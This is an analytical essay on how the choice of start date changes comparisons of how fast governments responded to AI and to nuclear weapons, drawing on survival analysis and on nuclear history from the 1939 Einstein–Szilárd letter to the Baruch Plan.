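# Choosing the start date when comparing the speed of AI governance and nuclear governance

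## What is being compared and how a delay is measured

The debate on how to govern artificial intelligence often draws comparisons with nuclear weapons, and many of these claim that governments are responding to AI faster, or more slowly, than they responded to the atomic bomb. Such a claim compares two delays. Each delay runs from a start date, when the counting begins, to an end event, the law, public body or treaty at which it stops. The end event usually has a date on an official document, but the writer has to choose the start date. For nuclear weapons, a writer may begin with the letter of August 1939 in which Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a uranium bomb, with the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, or with Hiroshima in August 1945. For AI, the usual candidates are AlexNet (the image-recognition network whose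 success in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning), the language model GPT-3 of 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT of November 2022, and GPT-4, a more capable model released in March 2023. The earliest and latest candidates are six years apart for nuclear weapons and more than ten years apart for AI, which is longer than several of the delays in dispute.

### A comparison with two unexplained dates

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, asks why firms and AI developers fail to coordinate even when restraint would benefit them all, and compares AI with earlier arms control on eight points, including time. Dasdan counts decades between the emergence of nuclear weapons and arms control ("1942-1968"). Modern deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, emerged around 2012, and Dasdan adds a forecast of an even chance of human-level AI within roughly two decades. Dasdan concludes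 that AI leaves far less time to build institutions.

1968 is easy to identify because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature that year. Dasdan names no event for 1942 (presumably it is the Chicago reaction) and gives no reason to prefer it to 1939 or 1945. The paper also does not explain why AI should start in 2012 rather than 2022. The same passage dates chemical arms control from 1925 to 1993, which is even odder because armies had been using poison gas on a large scale since 1915. The 1925 date refers to the Geneva Protocol, a treaty against the use of gas in war, so the chemical interval runs from one agreement to another, while the nuclear interval runs from a physics experiment to an agreement.

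The figures below show how much the choice of start date matters. They give the time AI governance had already taken by December 2025, the date of Dasdan's paper, counted in whole years as the paper does.

| Nuclear interval | AI start | AI years elapsed by 2025 | Share of the nuclear interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–1968 (26 years) | 2012 | 13 | 50% |
| 1945–1968 (23 years) | 2012 | 13 | 57% |
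| 1942–1968 (26 years) | 2022 | 3 | 12% |
| 1945–1968 (23 years) | 2022 | 3 | 13% |

Moving the nuclear start date from 1942 to 1945 makes little difference to the comparison, but moving the AI start date from 2012 to 2022 makes a large one. Governments have spent half the time that nuclear arms control took if we count from 2012, but have hardly begun if we count from 2022.

The forecast has the same problem, because Dasdan does not say when the two decades begin. If they begin in 2012, human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by 2032. Institutions then have 20 years, compared with 26 for nuclear arms control, which is less, though "far less" overstates the difference. If the two decades begin at the paper's date, the even-odds year is about 2045, and counting from 2012 gives AI governance 33 years, more than nuclear arms control had. Counting from 2022 to 2045 for AI and from 1945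 for nuclear weapons makes both intervals 23 years. The point about time therefore depends on the dates chosen, but the other seven points (verification, entry barriers and so on) do not, so Dasdan may still be right that AI is harder to govern.

### The optimistic use of the comparison

Dasdan draws a pessimistic lesson, but an optimist can use the same comparison. The optimist could argue that the world managed nuclear weapons even though they were extremely dangerous and the institutions for controlling them came late. No state has used one in war since 1945, and only nine states have them. Institutions for AI are arriving sooner, so on this argument there is some reason to expect that people will manage AI too.

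Robichaud (2023), writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, supplies much of the material for this argument but does not say that AI governance is the faster of the two. Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the grant-making organisation Longview Philanthropy, recalls that President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states could have military nuclear capabilities by the 1970s, which did not happen. The first international rules were weak, and Robichaud advises people worried about AI that they "should not despair" if their first rules are weak too, because rules can be strengthened. He writes that strengthening the nuclear rules took three decades and shocks such as India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991.

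The three decades could be counted from more than one start date. The Indian test came 29 years after Hiroshima, which fits, but that interval leaves out Iraq. The stricter inspection rules that followed the Iraqi discovery (the Additional Protocol of 1997) came 29 years after the 1968 NPT, and that interval includes both shocks. Elsewhere in the essay, Robichaud likens the present state of AI to nuclear science in the 1930s, and a reader who takes that as the start date gets an interval of about sixty years to the same Protocol. The historian Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?*, counts from the end of the Second World War and says it took "over a decade" to build the first international nuclear authority. None of these choices is unreasonable, but nobody argues for them.

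The optimistic argument rests on doubtful assumptions that comparing dates cannot test. One is that institutions kept the nuclear danger under control. Robichaud himself gives much of the credit to security guarantees from the superpowers, the threat of sanctions or force, and a norm against acquiring the bomb. He describes the early NPT as "more signal than barrier". If alliances were the main restraint in the 1960s, the date of a treaty does little to explain why the outcome was tolerable. Another assumption, which Dasdan's paper denies, is that the same number of years provides as much safety for AI as it did for nuclear weapons.

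Dates can test only one part of the optimist's case, the claim that AI institutions are arriving sooner than nuclear institutions did. This claim is easy to confuse with one about whether governments are keeping up with the technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, lists among the objections to copying existing institutions that AI development outstrips the institutional response. That objection compares governments with the technology, while the optimist compares today's governments with those of the 1940s and 1950s. Both can be right, because a government may act sooner than its predecessors did and still fall further behind the technology.

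### The end events

Comparing delays requires events of the same kind in nuclear and AI governance. Three kinds of event have a plausible nuclear example and at least a possible AI one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) provides a fourth nuclear date, which is useful because it came so late.

| Kind of end event | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First law | US Atomic Energy Act, signed 1 August 1946 | EU AI Act, in force 1 August 2024 |
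| First specialised state body | US Atomic Energy Commission, at work 1 January 1947 | UK AI Safety Institute, announced 2 November 2023 |
| First international agency founded by treaty | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), statute in force 29 July 1957 | None, or the World AI Cooperation Organization, agreement signed 16 July 2026 |
| Late milestone | NPT, opened for signature 1 July 1968, in force 5 March 1970 | None |

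The Atomic Energy Act placed American nuclear technology, until then an army project, under a civilian commission. The EU AI Act sets obligations for AI systems according to the risk they pose. Röhrlich calls it the world's first AI act, which is debatable because China's interim rules on generative AI services took effect almost a year earlier, on 15 August 2023. However, those are ministerial rules for one class of product rather than a general statute like the EU act. The dates used here also mark different events, since the American act is dated by its signature and the EU act by its entry into force. The EU institutions signed their act on 13 June 2024, so counting to signature would shorten the AI delay by seven weeks.

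The Atomic Energy Commission took over the laboratories and weapons plants of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, at the start of 1947. The British government announced its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, at the close of the international summit at Bletchley Park. The mismatch between starting work and being announced matters more here, because Congress and the president had created the American commission by law five months before it began work. The delay from Hiroshima is 1.0 years if measured to the commission's creation and 1.4 years if measured to the start of its work. "First" is again open to challenge, since France set up its Commissariat à l'énergie atomique in October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima. The American commission suits a comparison about control better, because it belonged to the only country that had the weapon.

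The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It grew out of a proposal that President Eisenhower made to the United Nations in December 1953. People who cite the nuclear precedent most often have the IAEA in mind. Röhrlich recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, held it up as a model before the US Senate in May 2023.

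Whether AI has anything of this kind depends on how one classifies the World AI Cooperation Organization agreement of July 2026. Its 29 signatories agreed to found an independent intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) calls the agreement a treaty. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania later signed, on 31 July (Fudan University, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes the organisation's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance on AI.

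The new organisation appears to be an international agency founded by treaty, but there are two reasons to doubt that its signing in Shanghai is equivalent to the founding of the IAEA. First, the date used for the IAEA is the day its statute came into force, nine months after it opened for signature in October 1956, and Xinhua's report of the Shanghai signing gives no date for entry into force. A consistent count would either wait for the Shanghai agreement to enter into force or move the IAEA's date back to 1956. Second, the founders Xinhua names are China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. They do not include the United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, whereas both superpowers belonged to the IAEA from the beginning. A reader who thinks an agency must include the leading powers will say that AI does not have one yet.

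The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, an earlier treaty, fails the test for a different reason. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, describes it as the first legally binding treaty on AI. It sets duties for its member states but does not found an agency comparable to the IAEA, so it belongs in a count of treaties and not in this row.

Under the NPT, states that had tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share them, and the other parties agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check. The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force twenty months later, in March 1970. Either date could serve as the milestone, but writers normally use the earlier one.

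All these pairs match by kind, a law with a law or an agency with an agency, but their powers can differ greatly. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's fissile material and built its bombs, while the AI Safety Institute began without statutory powers and tested models with the cooperation of their developers. Csernatoni found in October 2024 that most international AI initiatives were voluntary, and that the Council of Europe's convention lacked a robust mechanism for reporting and enforcement. The length of a delay doesn't reflect these differences in strength.

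### The arithmetic

A delay *D* is the end date *E* minus the start date *S*:

*D* = *E* − *S*

The delay ratio *R* divides the AI delay by the nuclear delay for the same kind of end event:

*R* = *D*(AI) ÷ *D*(nuclear)

Dividing the AI delay by the nuclear delay gives a ratio below 1 if AI governance was faster and above 1 if it was slower. For the first law, the start dates could be the release of ChatGPT (30 November 2022) and the bombing of Hiroshima (6 August 1945). The EU AI Act came into force 610 days after ChatGPT, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act 360 days after Hiroshima, so the ratio is about 1.7 and AI governance was slower. Changing only the nuclear start date, to the Einstein–Szilárd letter of 2 August 1939, lengthens the nuclear delay to 2,556 days. The ratio falls to 0.24, which makes AI governance about four times as fast.

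The reason is simple enough. If the start date moves back by *k* years, every delay from it grows by the same *k* years, so a delay of *D* becomes *D* + *k*. In proportion it grows by a factor of 1 + *k*/*D*. When *D* is large compared with *k*, the factor stays close to 1. When *D* is small, it explodes. From Hiroshima back to the letter *k* is 6.0 years, and the nuclear delays change like this:

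| End event | Years from Hiroshima (1945) | Years from the letter (1939) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | 1.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 times |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 1.4 | 7.4 | 5.3 times |
| IAEA | 12.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 times |
| NPT | 22.9 | 28.9 | 1.3 times |

It is true that the NPT took a generation whichever start date we choose between 1939 and 1945, but America legislated within a year only if we start counting in 1945.

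No AI end event is as insensitive to the choice of start date as the NPT. All the AI end events in the table fall within four years of ChatGPT, and moving the start date back from ChatGPT to AlexNet adds about ten years to each delay. The delay to the AI Safety Institute, for example, goes from eleven months to eleven years. The choice of start date is therefore more likely to mislead for AI than for nuclear governance, and this will remain true until there is an AI end event decades after every candidate start date.

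Precision matters for the same reason. Subtracting whole years gives a delay of 23 years for the NPT (1945 to 1968), close to the exact figure of 22.9. For the Atomic Energy Commission, it gives 2 years instead of 1.4, an error of more than 40%.

### What a measured delay requires

Statisticians have long dealt with this problem, mostly in medicine. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes until something happens, such as a death, a relapse or the failure of a machine. *Analysis of Survival Data* (Cox and Oakes, 1984) gives the classic requirements for such a measurement: a defined origin, an agreed scale for the passage of time, and a clear end. *Survival Data* (Cox, 2011) repeats the need for a clear origin and end point, and adds that the passage of time is normally defined "in the natural way". The University of Michigan lecture notes *Survival Analysis*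 illustrate the three requirements with a car. The origin is the day of purchase, the event is the need for a new transmission, and the scale may be years or miles.

The unit used to measure time can change a comparison, just as two cars of the same age, a taxi and a weekend car, can differ greatly in miles driven. *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications* describes hospital data in which two statistical models gave contradictory results, one using calendar time and the other using time since admission. An apparent harmful effect in calendar time turned out to be a product of the scale. For AI and nuclear weapons, one could likewise count generations of the technology instead of years, and AI governance would then look slower because so many AI models come out in a year. Calendar years have the advantage of meaning the same thing in 1946 and in 2024, and legislatures,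 elections and treaty conferences run on them.

The origin, or start date, is harder to choose. *Analysis of time-to-event for observational studies* (2020), a guide for medical researchers, says it should be unambiguous and comparable between individuals. In one example, researchers studying dementia among patients on lithium, a psychiatric drug, could start the clock at the first prescription. They could not do this when comparing those patients with the general population, because people who never took lithium have no first prescription, so they used age, which both groups have. Starting the nuclear clock at Hiroshima raises the same difficulty. The date is unambiguous, but the comparison needs a counterpart on the AI side, and whether one exists is debatable. Starting the AI clock "around 2012", for deep learning, has the opposite problem, because the event is real but nobody can say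 on which day it occurred.

A delay has no end date if the event has not happened. If the Shanghai organisation does not count, AI has no international agency, and only the minimum length of its delay is known. Statisticians call such an observation censored. In the notation of the Michigan notes, *T* is the true time to the event, *U* is the time until observation stops, and the observed value is the smaller of the two, min(*T*, *U*). Measured from ChatGPT, *U* passed four years at the end of November 2026, so the correct entry is "more than 4.0 years". Writing "4.0 years so far" next to the IAEA's 12.0 and concluding that AI is ahead would treat *U* as if it were *T*. Columbia Public Health's *Time-To-Event Data Analysis* warns that censoring leads to underestimates of the true time and points to special techniques that correct for it, but those techniques use information from many subjects,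 and this comparison has only two technologies.

### Lead-time bias

An early start date can produce a common error that doctors call lead-time bias. *Crunching Numbers*, an article by the US National Cancer Institute, explains it with a man who has lung cancer. If doctors diagnose the cancer when he is 67, after he develops a cough, and he dies at 70, he has survived for three years after diagnosis. If a screening test finds the same cancer when he is 60 and he still dies at 70, he has survived for ten. For a group of patients like him, screening raises the share still alive five years after diagnosis from 0% to 100%, but only because the count starts earlier, since nobody lives any longer.

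Even people who work with such numbers find the error hard to see. The article reports a survey of 412 American doctors by Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and their colleagues, in which 76% took better five-year survival as proof that a test saves lives.

In the history of governance, the end event corresponds to the death at 70. The Atomic Energy Act was signed on the same date whichever start date we choose. Counting from 1939 is like diagnosing the cancer earlier, because it lengthens the interval without changing when it ends. For cancer patients, the longer interval makes the screening test look better, but here it makes Congress look slow for taking seven years. Similarly, the EU looks ten years slower if we count from AlexNet rather than ChatGPT, even though its law came into force on the same day.

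The parallel is limited because the cancer example assumes that early diagnosis does not change the disease, whereas early warning of a technology may give governments a real chance to act. If they waste that chance, it is fair to count the extra years as part of the delay. The length of the interval from 1939 to 1945 does not show whether governments had such a chance. That depends on who knew what, and on whether anyone outside a secret programme could have acted on it.

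### A study that had to choose

Economists who measure how fast people adopt a new technology also have to choose a start date, and one prominent study shows a workable way to do it. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 in August and November 2024 and found that 39.6% used generative AI. To judge whether that was fast, they needed to compare it with use of the personal computer and the internet the same number of years after their introduction, which required a start date for each technology.

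They chose one rule for all three technologies: the clock starts with the first mass-market product. For the personal computer this gave the IBM PC, in August 1981. For the internet it gave April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation shut down its own network and opened the way to commercial traffic. For generative AI it gave ChatGPT, in November 2022. On these dates generative AI had reached nearly 40% of adults after two years, whereas computers stood at 20% after three years and the internet at 20% after two. At work the contest was closer, with 27% of workers using generative AI after two years and 25% using computers after three. (The revised figures in the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* are somewhat higher, with 45% of adults using it, and put generative AI ahead of the PC at work too.)

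Applying the rule still required judgement. In a footnote, Bick and colleagues acknowledge that three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, had gone on sale in 1977. Starting in that year would make the take-up of computers look slower, because the 1984 figure would describe a technology seven years old instead of three. They preferred the IBM machine because it was the first to sell over a million units. They also disclose that they chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT for the first mass-market product for each technology.

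The rejected date would have strengthened the conclusion, so 1981 is the cautious choice. Starting generative AI at GPT-3 in June 2020 would have weakened the conclusion. Generative AI would then have taken more than four years to reach 39.6%, and the internet, which rose from 20% in year two to 60% in year seven, would have been at roughly the same level after that long. Generative AI's lead over the internet therefore depends on the rule for choosing start dates. That rule gives a reason to leave GPT-3 out, because OpenAI first offered it to selected developers and not to the general public.

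Dasdan gives no such rule for "1942-1968" and "around 2012". The rule that Bick and colleagues used suits a study of users, but it doesn't work for comparing governments because atomic bombs never had a mass market. That comparison has to start from an event that both technologies have had.

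## Three starting points for nuclear governance

The three usual start dates for nuclear governance, and the still earlier discovery of nuclear fission, give the following delays in years.

| Start date | To the Atomic Energy Act (1946) | To the IAEA (1957) | To the NPT (1968) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | 7.6 | 18.6 | 29.5 |
| Einstein–Szilárd letter, 2 August 1939 | 7.0 | 18.0 | 28.9 |
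| Chicago pile, 2 December 1942 | 3.7 | 14.7 | 25.6 |
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 22.9 |

Two histories written with newer technologies in mind help choose between these dates. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes what different scientists and governments believed, and when, up to the end of the war. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) covers the attempts to put the bomb under international control, which began in 1944.

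### 1939: a warning to the president

Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus, in this case uranium, by a neutron. Each split releases energy. In the spring of 1939, physicists in New York and Paris found that it also releases a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei and start a chain reaction. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and had worried about bombs ever since. In the summer of 1939, he and two fellow Hungarians, Eugene Wigner and Edward Teller, persuaded Einstein to sign a letter to Roosevelt.

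In a letter dated 2 August 1939, Einstein told Roosevelt that uranium might soon become an important source of energy and that the situation called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action" (*Letter from Albert Einstein to FDR, 8/2/39*). He called extremely powerful bombs conceivable, "though much less certain", and described one arriving in a port by boat (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). He added that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. Alexander Sachs, an economist who had advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter on 11 October, after the outbreak of war delayed him, according to the National Archives' *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Eight days later, Roosevelt replied that he had convened a board to investigate, made up of the head of the Bureau of Standards and representatives of the Army and Navy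 (*President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939).

Starting from the letter makes sense if a government's response time should be counted from when its leader hears the warning. Strictly, that argument favours 11 October, when Roosevelt learned of the letter's contents, over 2 August, the date on the letter. Using the later date shortens the delay to the Atomic Energy Act by 70 days, from 7.0 years to 6.8.

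A more serious difficulty is that Einstein asked Roosevelt to support nuclear research, by keeping in touch with the physicists, securing a supply of uranium ore and helping to find money for experiments. He did not ask for limits on the technology or for talks with other countries about it. The seven years therefore run from a request to speed up nuclear research to a law to control its results. It would be odd to call Congress slow when nobody had asked it for such a law, particularly since the letter was private.

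The danger itself was public, though. Ord notes that French physicists published the decisive measurements in *Nature* in March and April 1939, and that on 29 April the *New York Times* carried an article on the possibility of large fission explosions, which any member of Congress could have read. But even the experts had no reliable opinion on whether such a bomb was practical. In May the French physicist Francis Perrin published an estimate that a bare sphere of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would need to weigh 44 tons to explode. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, said that making a bomb would mean turning the United States into one huge factory.

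Historians also disagree about how much the letter did. The National Archives page says the letter is credited with launching what became the Manhattan Project. Ord describes three wasted years in a badly run committee with little money. The United States spent about $15 million on the bomb in those three years and $1.8 billion in the next three. In research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on Szilárd's efforts, Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion to Ord's. MIRI's *New report* (2015) says she found that the letter prompted Roosevelt to create the committee, but that the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. The spending figures fit Ord's and Grace's accounts better, and they weaken the case for 1939 because they make the letter look more like a false start than the beginning of the American bomb programme.

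Ord gives Britain much of the credit for the real start. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists working there, calculated that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235. The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, which reported in July 1941 that about 10 kilograms would produce an explosion equal to 3,600 tons of TNT. That figure was within a factor of four of the Hiroshima bomb's explosive force, but the committee's estimate of the plant's cost was more than forty times too low. Lyman Briggs, the chairman of Roosevelt's committee, filed the report without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian in the British programme, had to fly to the United States to find out why nobody had answered.

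If the start date should be when a government had a credible estimate, July 1941 is a better choice than August 1939, and the delay to the Act falls to five years. July 1941 is not usually proposed, perhaps because few people outside the history of physics have heard of the MAUD report.

One could also start earlier, with the discovery of fission. Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, discovered it in December 1938, and the news was public within weeks. Everything that followed depended on this discovery, and scientists in every major country learned of it at about the same time, which was not true of any of the later events. But it was a discovery about nuclei, and three months passed before anyone showed that fission released the neutrons a chain reaction needs. Moving the start from the letter to the discovery adds only about seven months to each delay, so the choice between them makes little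 difference.

Going back to the first warning of any kind would change the figures more. Szilárd patented the chain reaction in 1934 and gave the patent to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart reports in *Scientists with a secret* that Szilárd warned the British authorities of explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. If the clock starts when a government is first told, it therefore starts in 1936, ten years before the Atomic Energy Act. Few people would accept that date because, according to Weart, leading British physicists thought Szilárd's scheme unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind at the time. A warning has to be believable to start the clock, and the 1939 letter was only partly believable.

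### 1942: the Chicago pile

On 2 December 1942 Enrico Fermi and his colleagues achieved the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction. Their reactor was a "pile" of graphite and uranium built under the stands of a football stadium at the University of Chicago. The graphite slowed the neutrons, which made them more likely to split further nuclei. Rods that absorbed neutrons kept the reaction from growing out of control.

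The experiment that afternoon proved that a self-sustaining reaction was possible. Anyone who thinks governments should not regulate a speculative technology, or who wants a start date that a physicist could defend, has a reason to start here. Experimental proof could also matter politically. After the war, Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the German programme, came to think that his team had missed its chance in April 1942, when one of its reactors first produced more neutrons than it absorbed. In Ord's account, the Germans could have used that result to argue for a much larger programme, but did not.

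The pile experiment resolved only some of the uncertainty about the bomb, however. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, which American factories separated from ordinary uranium, and in principle that route did not require a reactor. The other kind of bomb used plutonium, which reactors make from ordinary uranium. It also needed a further invention, a shell of explosives that squeezes the plutonium fast enough to stop it from fizzling, and Ord counts this among the hardest steps in the programme. Roosevelt's decision to build the bomb did not depend on the pile either. Ord dates the major American commitment to September 1942, when the army put Leslie Groves in charge and the project received the highest priority, about ten weeks before the experiment.

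Secrecy is an even stronger objection, at least when comparing laws and treaties. After reading the British report in 1941, Roosevelt reserved nuclear policy for a small committee. Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, told the scientists not even to discuss it. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944 and about half a million over its lifetime, most of whom did not know what they were making. Congress funded the project without knowing its purpose either, apart from a few leaders whom officials briefed in 1944. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilárd in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for its two billion dollars. Truman learned the essentials only after becoming president in April 1945.

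The Soviet government was better informed than most American legislators. John Cairncross, a private secretary to a British minister, passed Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, around the time American scientists saw it. By March 1943, three months after the Chicago experiment, Soviet spies had reported that reactors could run on ordinary uranium and would make plutonium.

In these conditions Roosevelt could still govern by issuing orders, signing secret agreements and buying up uranium, and he did all three. But Congress could not debate a law about something it had never heard of, and a treaty open to all states was impossible in the middle of a world war. The bombing of Hiroshima came 978 days into the 1,338 between the pile and the Atomic Energy Act, so Congress had no chance to act for nearly three quarters of the delay.

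A fair objection to this is that the government chose to keep the technology secret, so the legislature's ignorance hardly excuses the state's delay. That objection holds if the comparison is about the speed of the state as a whole, but a claim about how quickly lawmakers react to a new technology has to leave out the secret years. Even for the state as a whole, 1942 is an awkward start date, because the president had known for three years that an atomic bomb was possible and had already committed himself to the project.

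### 1945: Trinity and Hiroshima

The Manhattan Project tested its first bomb, a plutonium device, in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The test was code-named Trinity. Three weeks later, on 6 August, an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Ord estimates that the bomb killed 70,000 people immediately and 140,000 within five months.

Trinity is a possible starting point because it was the first proof that an atomic bomb worked, but the test was as secret as the pile had been. The army explained the flash to local people as an accident at an ammunition store. At the Potsdam conference, which opened the next day, Truman avoided telling Stalin clearly what the Americans had. Counting from Trinity instead of Hiroshima hardly affects the arithmetic. It lengthens the delay to the Atomic Energy Act from 360 to 381 days, and the delay to the NPT by a quarter of one percent.

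The bomb became public knowledge on 6 August, when Truman announced it. On 12 August the government published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the Manhattan Project had made it. By September, polls showed that about 70% of Americans did not want to share the atomic secret with other countries, and 90% thought the United States could not keep it for long. Physicists left their laboratories to lobby in Washington. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that serious proposals for international control came late because the weapon had been secret, and that efforts to make sense of it accelerated dramatically once it was public. Every end event in this comparison needed open politics, so 6 August is the first date from which all of them were possible.

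Counting from Hiroshima leaves out six years of earlier knowledge, so some officials who had used that time to prepare seem to have only just learned of the issue. War Department lawyers drafted a bill on atomic energy in July 1945, before Hiroshima, and its sponsors introduced it in Congress in October as the May–Johnson bill. Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had proposed international inspection in a memorandum of September 1944, in which they also warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than a year later than they had warned.

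Wartime planning gave the American law less of a head start than it seems, because the War Department's bill failed. Scientists disliked the power it gave to the military, and Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission on 20 December 1945. Truman signed an amended version 224 days later. Most of the year between Hiroshima and the Act went into an open political fight that nobody had prepared for in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the wartime thinking about international control as cursory. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had hoped to trade atomic information for political liberalisation inside the Soviet Union, which they call a complete misunderstanding of what the Soviets wanted.

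A less familiar objection is that politics after Hiroshima was only partly open. The public knew that the bomb existed, but neither the public nor most of the government knew how many the United States had. In January 1946 military planners drew up a war plan that required 196 atomic bombs, and at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947. Groves told politicians that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, and few could challenge him because he controlled the information. If the comparison should start when politics became fully informed, the start date would be well after 1945, and politics may never have reached that point.

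Hiroshima is the most defensible start date for measuring how long it took to pass a law or found an agency. The 1939 letter is better for judging how well a government used the time between an early warning and a finished weapon. The Chicago pile serves neither purpose well, because it came after the first warning but before governments could respond openly.

### The first responses

The first responses came so soon after Hiroshima that the gap is easier to measure in days than in years. The right-hand column shows how much of that speed is due to choosing Hiroshima as the start date.

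| Response | Date | Days after Hiroshima | Years after the 1939 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truman's message to Congress on atomic energy | 3 October 1945 | 58 | 6.2 |
| Joint declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada | 15 November 1945 | 101 | 6.3 |
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | 24 January 1946 | 171 | 6.5 |
| Baruch Plan | 14 June 1946 | 312 | 6.9 |
| Atomic Energy Act | 1 August 1946 | 360 | 7.0 |

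In his message of 3 October, Truman asked Congress to create a commission to control atomic energy at home, and announced that he would open talks with other countries, beginning with Britain and Canada. In December, at a conference in Moscow, Stalin's government agreed that the United Nations should study the control of atomic energy. The UN General Assembly set up a commission to do this in January 1946, in its first resolution.

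That commission was an international body devoted to nuclear technology, and it existed less than six months after Hiroshima. Counting it as the first international institution would cut the nuclear delay from 12.0 years to 0.5. It does not qualify under the definition used here, because the General Assembly created it by resolution as a place to negotiate, and no treaty gave it powers of its own. A writer who wants nuclear governance to look fast could still cite it accurately.

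The American proposal to the commission was far more ambitious than the agency that eventually emerged. It grew out of a report that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer largely wrote, overseen by Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator. The report proposed that an international authority own every uranium mine and every dangerous plant in the world, and license and inspect the rest. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, left more of the industry in private hands but demanded swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He also wanted the process to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything.

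Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with his own plan. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and the veto would stay. The Americans could not accept this because only the United States had any atomic weapons. When the commission voted on the American plan in December 1946, ten members supported it, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the Truman administration had already given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for its propaganda value.

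The early start did not bring early control. The IAEA was founded eleven years after Baruch's speech. American and Soviet work on weapons continued throughout the talks, and the number of bombs in the world rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that faster or better diplomacy could have shortened those eleven years. They call the failure overdetermined, meaning any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last. Any inspection strict enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Moscow regarded as vital to its safety. They add that the episode is a single case and that chance events could have changed the outcome. If they are right, the twelve years from Hiroshima to the IAEA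 are weak evidence of how quickly diplomats react to a new technology, because the diplomats had a proposal ready in ten months and most of the remaining time reflects a conflict between two states.

### Controls before Hiroshima

Several attempts to control nuclear technology came before August 1945. A count that begins at Hiroshima excludes them because their delays would be negative.

| Control | Date | Years after the 1939 letter | Years before Hiroshima |
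|---|---|---|---|
| American physicists' censorship of fission papers | June 1940 | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| Quebec Agreement | August 1943 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Combined Development Trust | June 1944 | 4.9 | 1.1 |

The physicists acted first. In February 1939 Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the French work on fission in Paris, suggesting that they might have to stop publishing. He had already approached Fermi in New York, who replied "Nuts!" but agreed in March to hold back the Columbia University group's papers after Szilárd and Teller outvoted him. At the end of the month Szilárd's circle proposed a formal arrangement. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, and share the results privately with laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark, but the journals would delay printing. Leading British physicists promised support.

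Joliot-Curie refused for several reasons, according to Weart. He believed in open science, needed publications to attract money, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with no official standing. He had also read a mistaken press report that an American group had already published the key result. His team's next paper appeared on 22 April, and within weeks physicists in Britain and Germany had alerted their governments.

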